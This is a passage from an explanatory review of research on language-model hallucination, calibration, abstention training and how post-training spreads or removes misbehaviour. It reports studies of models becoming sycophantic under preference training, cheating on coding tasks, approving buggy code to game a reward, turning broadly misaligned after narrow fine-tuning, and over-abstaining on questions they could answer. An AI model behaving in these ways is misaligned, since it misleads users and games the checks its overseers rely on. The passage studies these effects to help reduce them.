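|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' training data did not include the medical test or the mathematics problems, so the probes had learned something more general than a list of suspicious names. They transferred less well from short answers to long ones, and probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

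A probe attached to one model also worked on text written by another, with its score usually falling by only 0.02 to 0.04. This suggests that the probe detects partly whether the model reading the text recognises the fact, and not only signs that the model writing it was guessing.

These scores are still too low for many uses. When set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine details in long answers, the best probes caught about 70% of the fabricated ones. If 20 details in a set of 100 were fabricated, the probe would catch 14, miss six and wrongly flag eight of the other 80. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer and replacing it with an abstention whenever a probe's score rose too high. On SimpleQA, reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also removed about half of the correct answers. The labelling process was imperfect too, missing 19% of planted errors in a test and wrongly flagging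 16% of the unchanged details.

### A default refusal and what switches it off

A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, changed a network's internal activity and observed the effect on its answers. They used a tool to break the activity of the base version of Google's Gemma 2 into simpler components. One component became active at names the model could recall facts about, and another at unfamiliar names, including "Michael Joordan" and a film called "20 Angry Men". This held for basketball players, films, cities and songs.

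Ferrando and colleagues then strengthened the unfamiliar-name component in the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model, which made it refuse almost every question about people and things it did not know. Removing the component greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. Because the components came from the base model, the researchers conclude that fine-tuning reused a signal that existed after pretraining. This is direct evidence against the claim that transformers have no internal state corresponding to ignorance.

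Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default and pushes the model towards declining to answer. (A feature here is a pattern of internal activity that researchers have linked to a concept.) A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress this refusal, and the model answers. An invented name, Michael Batkin, doesn't suppress it. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

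The same thing can happen without interference if a name is only half familiar. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the features for known people, which made the model less likely to decline. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. A model may recognise an author without being able to recall a title, which could help explain why models invent references. The singleton rate explains invented references poorly.

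The account is incomplete. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The researchers also had to change the features by much more than their normal range, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

### When a wrong answer looks like a known fact

Recognising a person is different from knowing a particular fact about them. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The model has plenty of information linking Obama to Chicago, and the same association would produce a correct answer about where he worked.

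To find such errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model answers. If this changed the model's predictions a lot, the wrong answer had depended on an association with the name. If it changed them little, the model had probably guessed from the form of the question. They sorted wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 into these two groups and tested how well different signals separated each group from correct answers.

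| Signal (AUROC) | Errors with little link to the name | Errors from a strong association |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final token's activity | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

When an error came from a strong association, the probability the model assigned to its answer was no better than chance at detecting the error. Methods that compare repeated answers also detected these errors poorly. Fine-tuning was less effective on them too. A model trained to refuse questions that led to these errors refused only 33% of new ones, while a model trained on the other group refused 82%.

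Part of the contrast comes from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They chose the second group because it relied heavily on the name, as correct recall does. But changing other parts of the network's activity also affected this group and the correct answers similarly, which the definition did not guarantee.

Errors from strong associations made up 16% of Llama 3's wrong answers overall, but about 29% for the most popular subjects. These signals would therefore miss a larger share of the errors seen by a user who mostly asks about famous people. The experiments used two small models and short factual completions, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots.

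*It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a small but detailed case study by the blogger shubhamg, tests newer models. In an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, Jerry takes a lie-detector test, although George is the character known for lying. shubhamg sent Claude Opus 4.8 a badly typed question that correctly referred to Jerry. In 19 of 30 attempts, the model wrongly corrected the user, replacing Jerry with George. Its successor, Opus 5, did so in two of 30. More thinking effort did not prevent the mistake in either model.

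Opus 4.8 evidently had the right fact, because it answered a clearly worded version correctly in 179 of 180 attempts. On the badly typed version, 19 of its 30 replies were wrong. If the other 11 all said it was Jerry, the semantic entropy of the 30 replies would be 0.66, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two meanings. Sampling repeatedly would have revealed uncertainty that didn't show in the wording of a single answer. The study can't show how common such errors are, because shubhamg chose the question after seeing a model get it wrong.

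### Calibration after post-training

OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 became less calibrated after reinforcement learning may have a simple explanation. Suppose a model gives option B a 60% chance of being right and the other three options 20%, 10% and 10%. If those probabilities are accurate, the model is right 42% of the time when it chooses options in proportion to them, and 60% of the time when it always chooses B. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore pushes the probability of B towards 100%, and the output no longer shows that the model was only 60% sure.

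The information about uncertainty may survive this change. Kadavath and colleagues found that an early Anthropic model looked badly calibrated after reinforcement learning, but that raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. Raising the temperature makes a model's probabilities more even without changing the order of the options. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns a 95% probability into 76%. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this adjustment could not repair.

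Chatbot users see a model's words but not its probabilities, so *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to state a confidence with each answer. Some of the 200 multiple-choice questions, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, could be answered only by someone who had been there. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that states 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

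Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) scores, both 0.103, while five models did worse than the guessing score. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, recent Google model, at 0.367. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort, but did not improve further with high effort (0.121).

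A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. But the Brier score rewards both accuracy and good judgment about one's own answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence for every question. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% for every question. The volunteer's confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones better than Gemini's did, although Gemini's clearly helped too.

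These results count against the claim that stated confidence only imitates how people talk, at least for the best models. They don't show that the same models would express uncertainty unprompted in conversation, because the test required a probability for every answer. Kalai and colleagues propose testing behaviour directly by telling a model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, then comparing its accuracy and error rates at different thresholds. A model could pass this test without stating a probability if it abstained on the right questions.

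## What fine-tuning does to hallucination

Post-training could reduce hallucination by adding facts a model lacks, or by teaching it to abstain when its internal activity indicates that it doesn't know. Adding facts can damage what the model already knows. Teaching it to abstain has worked better, provided the scoring makes abstaining worthwhile.

### What goes into post-training

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to produce those answers, raising the probability of each token in them, as in pretraining. This turns a base model, which might continue a question with more questions, into one that answers it. The developer chooses these answers without accounting for what the model knows. If an expert writes down a birthday that the model has never seen, training pushes the model towards giving a specific date even when it has no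 information about the date.

In learning from human preference, people compare two of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. This network then scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning. A variant called direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the model directly on the compared pairs. A rater who doesn't know someone's birthday can't tell a correct date from an invented one, and may prefer either to "I don't know".

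Reinforcement learning against automatic checks replaces the rater with a program that compares the final answer with a reference or runs the model's code. In a common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to the same question, the program scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every answer gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group.

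LeCun's description of experts writing answers and developers retraining on them fits supervised fine-tuning best. Much of the work no longer needs experts. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model compares the responses. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also uses a language model to classify whether a response is an abstention. People still choose the questions, supply many of the reference answers and set how many points each kind of response earns.

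### Teaching a model new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when fine-tuning examples contain facts the model doesn't know. They used a base version of Google's PaLM 2 and questions built from the Wikidata database. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question repeatedly with different worked examples. A fact was "highly known" if the model's top answer was always right, "maybe known" if it was sometimes right, and "unknown" if even random sampling never produced the right answer.

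The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. It usually did best on test questions after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. By 50 passes it had memorised everything. The table shows the effect on test questions, none of which appeared in the training data.

| Fine-tuning examples | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, best stopping point | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
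|---|---|---|---|---|
| All highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| All maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| All unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After memorising unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers about 44% of the facts it had known best. A simple formula captured most of the pattern across different mixtures:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and u is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. If the set is half known and half unknown, the formula predicts 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned everything. Stopping early therefore avoids most of the harm, but the model then fails to learn most of the new facts.

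Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found a way around this trade-off in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. In the smallest model, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. When they left the unknown facts out of training, it stayed at about 96%.

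Their remedy, self-distillation, penalises the model when its output probabilities drift from those of an earlier copy. The model learned almost as many new facts as before (within 1.5 percentage points), and its accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points. The method also worked on 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation, which did not reduce the quality of the answers.

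An experiment by Kaplan and colleagues suggests that new facts interfere with a model's stored facts about similar names, much as Smith and colleagues proposed for invented references. The experiment used invented places, some with plausible names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb42". After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan, while even a million facts about random labels caused almost no forgetting. Researchers had suspected that unknown facts teach a model to answer regardless of what it knows, but in that case both kinds of name should have done similar harm.

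This experiment did not test questions the model could never answer, where a habit of answering could still matter. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar training examples. A model will therefore produce confident dates if those responses were confident dates, and should abstain more if they were abstentions.

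For arbitrary facts, these experiments support LeCun's long-tail argument. The model has to learn each fact separately, and learning one may corrupt another it has already stored. Abstention is more promising, because "answer only if you are likely to be right" is a single rule that applies to every question.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues point out that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever information the model has. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has no chance.

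Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). Nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each response from 1 to 10, and the instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. Language models also help grade three of the other nine tests, and may occasionally mark a wrong answer as right. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more hallucination tests will achieve little while the main tests still reward guessing.

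A test affects a model only through developers' choices, and developers often use the same scoring in reinforcement learning. *TruthRL* (2025) gives the example of two responses, one false and one an abstention, in a group trained with GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the group's average. If every response that isn't correct gets −1, both rewards equal the average, and training can't favour the abstention. If the abstention gets 0 and the false answer gets −1, the abstention is above average and becomes more likely.

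Kalai and colleagues attach a scoring rule to the confidence thresholds they propose. If the instructions state a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model that has a probability q of being right, the expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if q is greater than t. The table shows how the decision changes with the threshold.

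| Threshold (t) | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 0.75, answering raises the model's expected score only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would raise the expected score above 67%.) Some exams for people have also penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

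Subtracting one point for each wrong answer reverses the ranking of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini in OpenAI's SimpleQA results. On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads 24% to 22%, but with the penalty it scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. A model that always abstained would beat both with a score of zero, though neither model's instructions mentioned a penalty.

Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, said in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that developers could instead change pretraining to penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction, but that this might have other undesirable consequences.

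### The rise in hallucination with o3

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was more accurate than its predecessor, o1, but also made more false statements. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports this result on PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly available facts about people. The card does not give the denominator for its rates, so the last two columns of the table are based on the assumption that the rates are percentages of all questions.

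| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Right, as share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |

On this reading, o3 gave 29 more answers per 100 questions than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Right-or-wrong grading counts only the 12 extra right answers. Under the penalty rule, o3 would score higher than o1 at thresholds below about 41% and lower above that. A user who wanted leads to check might therefore prefer o3, while one who planned to rely on the answers would be better off with o1.

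OpenAI wrote that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and that explaining the results would require more research. The difference was smaller on SimpleQA, where wrong answers rose from 44% to 51% and correct ones from 47% to 49%. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor results to its smaller size, since smaller models know less about the world.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers is a plausible cause, because other reasoning models have shown similar changes. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal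 activity reflected whether a problem was solvable even when they failed to abstain.

Rewarding only the final answer can also reinforce false statements in the reasoning that leads to it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give the example of a model that correctly names Mount Everest after suggesting that the mountain is in Arizona. GRPO makes the whole response more likely, including the part about Arizona. In six open models trained on factual questions, about a quarter to just over half of the sentences in the reasoning contained a hallucinated fact.

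Atmakuru and Goyal turned such statements into multiple-choice questions and tested the models at different points in training. The models became 4.83 percentage points more likely to choose false statements from rewarded responses, compared with 0.17 points for false statements that training had not rewarded. They also became 7.23% less likely, on average, to abstain on questions about the rewarded falsehoods. The models memorised retracted falsehoods about as strongly as the others. Choosing a falsehood from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, so these figures don't measure how often users would see one. But the models also became more likely to generate the falsehoods.

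DeepSeek-R1 can check its working when it counts letters, but a model recalling a mountain's location has nothing to check against, so the extra possibilities it writes out are often false. Some methods therefore score the reasoning as well as the answer. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalised unsupported steps, which reduced hallucination while maintaining or improving accuracy.

OpenAI's later models reversed the trend, at least on SimpleQA, where gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* listed factuality among the advances the company carried over from its largest model, GPT-6 Astra, to smaller ones by training them similarly.

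An update can also make a model less accurate. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna on October 29 to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Factual errors rose on all six of OpenAI's measures compared with the version released three weeks earlier, though they stayed below those of the previous model, from August. On a health test, the average answer became 12% shorter and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100.

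These cases are evidence that training choices have a large effect on hallucination. A feature these models share, such as generating text token by token, can't by itself explain why the rate rose and then fell, but it could explain why the rate never reached zero. The comparisons are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because OpenAI does not publish full details of its models' designs or training.

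### Paying for calibration and abstention

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state a confidence, c, with each answer and changed the reward to

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second part is the Brier score, so a wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

A model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence accurately. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, which gives an expected reward of p². A certainly wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly zero, which is less than p² for any answer that might be right. This would not always hold with a logarithmic penalty. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5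 − 0.69, or −0.19, so the model would do better to give a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs to read. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to find the answer. The table compares the base model with one version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and another trained with the new reward. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC measures how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

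| Test and training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of question: base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Familiar: ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Familiar: calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six unfamiliar datasets: base model | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Unfamiliar: ordinary reinforcement learning | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar: calibration reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

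After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The calibration reward made that confidence informative but lowered accuracy on the familiar questions by 0.9 points. The model still answered every question, so users would see fewer false answers only if someone discarded the low-confidence answers.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained models to make that decision themselves, using thresholds like those Kalai and colleagues proposed. An earlier attempt had failed because the model behaved the same at every threshold. He and colleagues traced this to GRPO's usual practice of dividing each score's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation.

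Suppose four of eight answers are right and earn 1 point each, and the other four are wrong. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the adjusted scores are +1 and −1. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the adjusted scores are still +1 and −1 and the larger penalty has no effect. He and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation and, to keep training stable, gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds.

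Their 4-billion-parameter model then abstained more often when they raised the threshold from 10% to 90%. Across eight tests, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Multiplying these averages suggests that wrong answers fell from about 26 to 10 per 100 questions and right answers fell from 55 to 41, so nearly half of the additional abstentions were on questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

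Papers on other methods report smaller losses in performance, although their tests differ. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains a model to draft an answer, generate and answer a question that checks it, compare the two results, and answer or abstain. This reduced hallucination by 9.7% to 53.3% across models, and reduced the share of correct answers recovered by 0.4% to 5.7%. The training excludes hallucinated drafts from the text the model learns to produce, which avoids the problem Atmakuru and Goyal found. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

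In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), accuracy held up when the instructions required the model to answer every question, and hallucination fell as the confidence threshold for answering rose. Hallucination reached zero when the threshold was set at certainty, but a model can also reach zero by refusing every question.

Rewarding abstention too highly can make a model give up on questions it can answer. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics problems that it initially answered correctly 70% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, answering scores higher on average than abstaining as long as "I don't know" earns less than 0.7 points. When the reward for abstaining was high enough, the model ended up answering no more than a fifth of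 the problems.

In theory, the model should have abstained only on problems where its chance of success was lower than the reward for abstaining. But training on one problem also changes how the model responds to others, so rewarding it for abstaining on hard problems can make it abstain more on easy ones too.

Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar balance when models had to judge whether computer programs contained bugs. Training rewarded the answer "correct" without checking it, but rewarded "buggy" only if the model gave an input that made the program fail. When the reward for "correct" was too high, models approved buggy programs. When the average reward for "buggy" was three times as high as for "correct", two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. In a related logic task, after a model had learned to give the wrong answer, a probe could still read the right one from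 its internal activity.

### Whether abstention carries over to unfamiliar subjects

Results are mixed on whether learned abstention transfers to new kinds of questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model abstained better in most of eight domains, including some outside its training, with a modest loss of accuracy in safety-sensitive ones. *Do I Really Know?* also found that training on one dataset helped on others. But *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which trained models on questions about time, concluded that their ability to abstain was difficult to transfer and that reinforcement learning made them overconfident. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which abstention learned through instruction tuning transferred poorly, and other work in which fine-tuning weakened abstention.

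Part of the disagreement may come from not separating a model's ability to rank questions by how likely it is to be right from its ability to choose the confidence level below which it should decline to answer. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the model ranked unfamiliar questions almost as well as familiar ones (AUROC of 0.68 versus 0.69), but its confidence levels were less accurate on the unfamiliar questions, where calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022.

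*You Only Pass Once* (2026) found the same weakness in abstention. Its researchers trained a small classifier, attached to an unchanged 7-billion-parameter model, to abstain when a question lacked the necessary information. On an unfamiliar dataset, one version's scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.93, but the cut-off it had learned did not suit the new questions. Another version scored 0.682 on the same dataset, slightly below the 0.702 the model achieved without training when the prompt offered "cannot answer" as an option. A developer may therefore need to reset the cut-off for each subject, which takes far fewer examples than teaching the model every answer.

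Damani and colleagues trained a model on questions about supplied paragraphs, and its calibration also improved on mathematics, science and trivia. This transfer was imperfect, but it counts against the premise that fine-tuning corrects cases one at a time.

Obscure facts remain the hardest test. He and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics and on questions that combine several facts, then tested it on SimpleQA Verified. It got only 8% right when it had to answer every question, so a model that could detect its likely errors would have refused almost all of them at a high threshold. Their model scored much better than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning (−0.13 against −0.31 on a measure that penalises wrong answers), which suggests that it abstained more. But across thresholds from 0 to 90%, the accuracy of the answers it gave fell short of the target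 by an average of 37 percentage points, the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning.

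## Whether training removes other misbehaviour

Developers also use post-training to remove misbehaviour such as flattering users, cheating on tasks and deceiving people. Training a model on one narrow kind of conduct often changes many other kinds, though developers can't yet predict well which ones. This counts against LeCun's premise that fine-tuning corrects cases one at a time, which implies that the rest of the model's conduct would stay the same.

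### How narrow training spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began giving toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational material.

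The educational examples also taught the models to write insecure code, so that skill alone can't explain the change. A common explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and post-training selects one of them. Unlike writing flawed code for a security class, slipping it to someone who asked for help fits a malicious character, who would give bad advice on other subjects too.

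Other researchers doubt that malicious data is the main cause. *Position* (2026), a critique of this research, reports results from models fine-tuned on two harmless sets of examples, one about aesthetic preferences and one about scatological ones. A judge model classed 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers as misaligned, respectively, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used deliberately misaligned code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but mainly because of a difference in response length. After the researchers removed that difference, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

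The usual test is also crude. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour misbehaved in very different ways, and that the standard method can count a loss of ability as misalignment. None of this supports LeCun's premise, however. If even harmless examples change a model's answers to unrelated questions, the effects of fine-tuning are not confined to the cases it trains on.

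Good conduct can also spread. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They used a language model to write conversations that called for one of 15 traits, such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They made these conversations 5% of one model's reinforcement learning and gave another model the same amount of ordinary training. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 separately constructed tests and averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53.

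In a stricter version, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model still did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On coding tasks with no honest solution, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Rewarding general helpfulness on the original mixture of conversations produced no significant gain, so the improvement came from what the training rewarded.

Part of the improvement may come from the model refusing more often. The model trained on all the traits refused 24% of requests in the alignment tests, against 13% for the comparison model, and its refusal rate in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. It still did better than the comparison model on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that neither model refused. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 tests built from real user traffic, so the benefit in ordinary use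 may be smaller than the headline figure.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on scales where higher is better.

| Test | Fall without the reinforcement learning stage | Fall after training on good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
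| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the harm spread to other behaviour much less in the second. The first model had not gone through this stage of reinforcement learning at all, so the second model's protection may come from reinforcement learning in general.

Developers would need to know in advance which other behaviours such training will affect. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on one value at a time, using values from Anthropic's document on how it wants Claude to behave. They then measured how the training changed each model's choices when other values conflicted. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would affect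 the other (a correlation of 0.05). Comparing the network's internal activity gave better predictions, with a correlation of 0.45, but the highest possible was about 0.89. Liu and colleagues cite a case where training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

Corrections can also be shallow. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites one study in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour that earlier fine-tuning had taught, and another in which fine-tuning repaired emergent misalignment only in chat-like settings.

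### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with the user at the cost of truth. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how learning from human preferences can increase it. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the reward model's score, and β is how strongly training pushes towards high scores. The change in how often the model agrees with a user's false belief is then

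change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

A is 1 if a response agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them, and Z is the average of e^(βr). The covariance and the average are both taken over the model's responses before this training. Agreement becomes more common if e^(βr) is higher on average for agreeing responses than for correcting ones, and less common if it is lower.

For illustration, suppose that every agreeing response scores exactly one point more, or one point less, than every correction.

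| Strength of training (β) | Agreement scores higher, model agreed 30% of the time | Correction scores higher, model agreed 30% of the time | Agreement scores higher, model agreed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 54% | 14% | 3% |
| 2 | 76% | 5% | 7% |
| 3 | 90% | 2% | 17% |

The bias toward agreement in the reward model's scores comes from the people who compare responses. They may prefer a supportive answer or share the user's mistake. A majority preference for agreement doesn't always produce this bias, because the reward model fits the log-odds of each comparison. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response in nine comparisons out of ten, and 1% prefer it in the tenth. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average.

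Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. As the theory predicts, generating more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

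They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the table's example, a penalty of one point would keep agreement at its original rate. They haven't tested how well the smallest sufficient penalty preserves a model's other abilities. The method also requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

The same reasoning applies to traits that nobody intended to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which a very simple model was trained with GRPO and some of its actions were given a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when it happened to accompany high-quality actions and less common when it accompanied poor ones.

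Two studies from October 2026 disagree about when sycophancy appears. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished chatbots, on multiple-choice questions. When a prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every base model already shifted towards B, and the shift was larger when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger. After post-training, the professor's claim mostly still had the larger effect.

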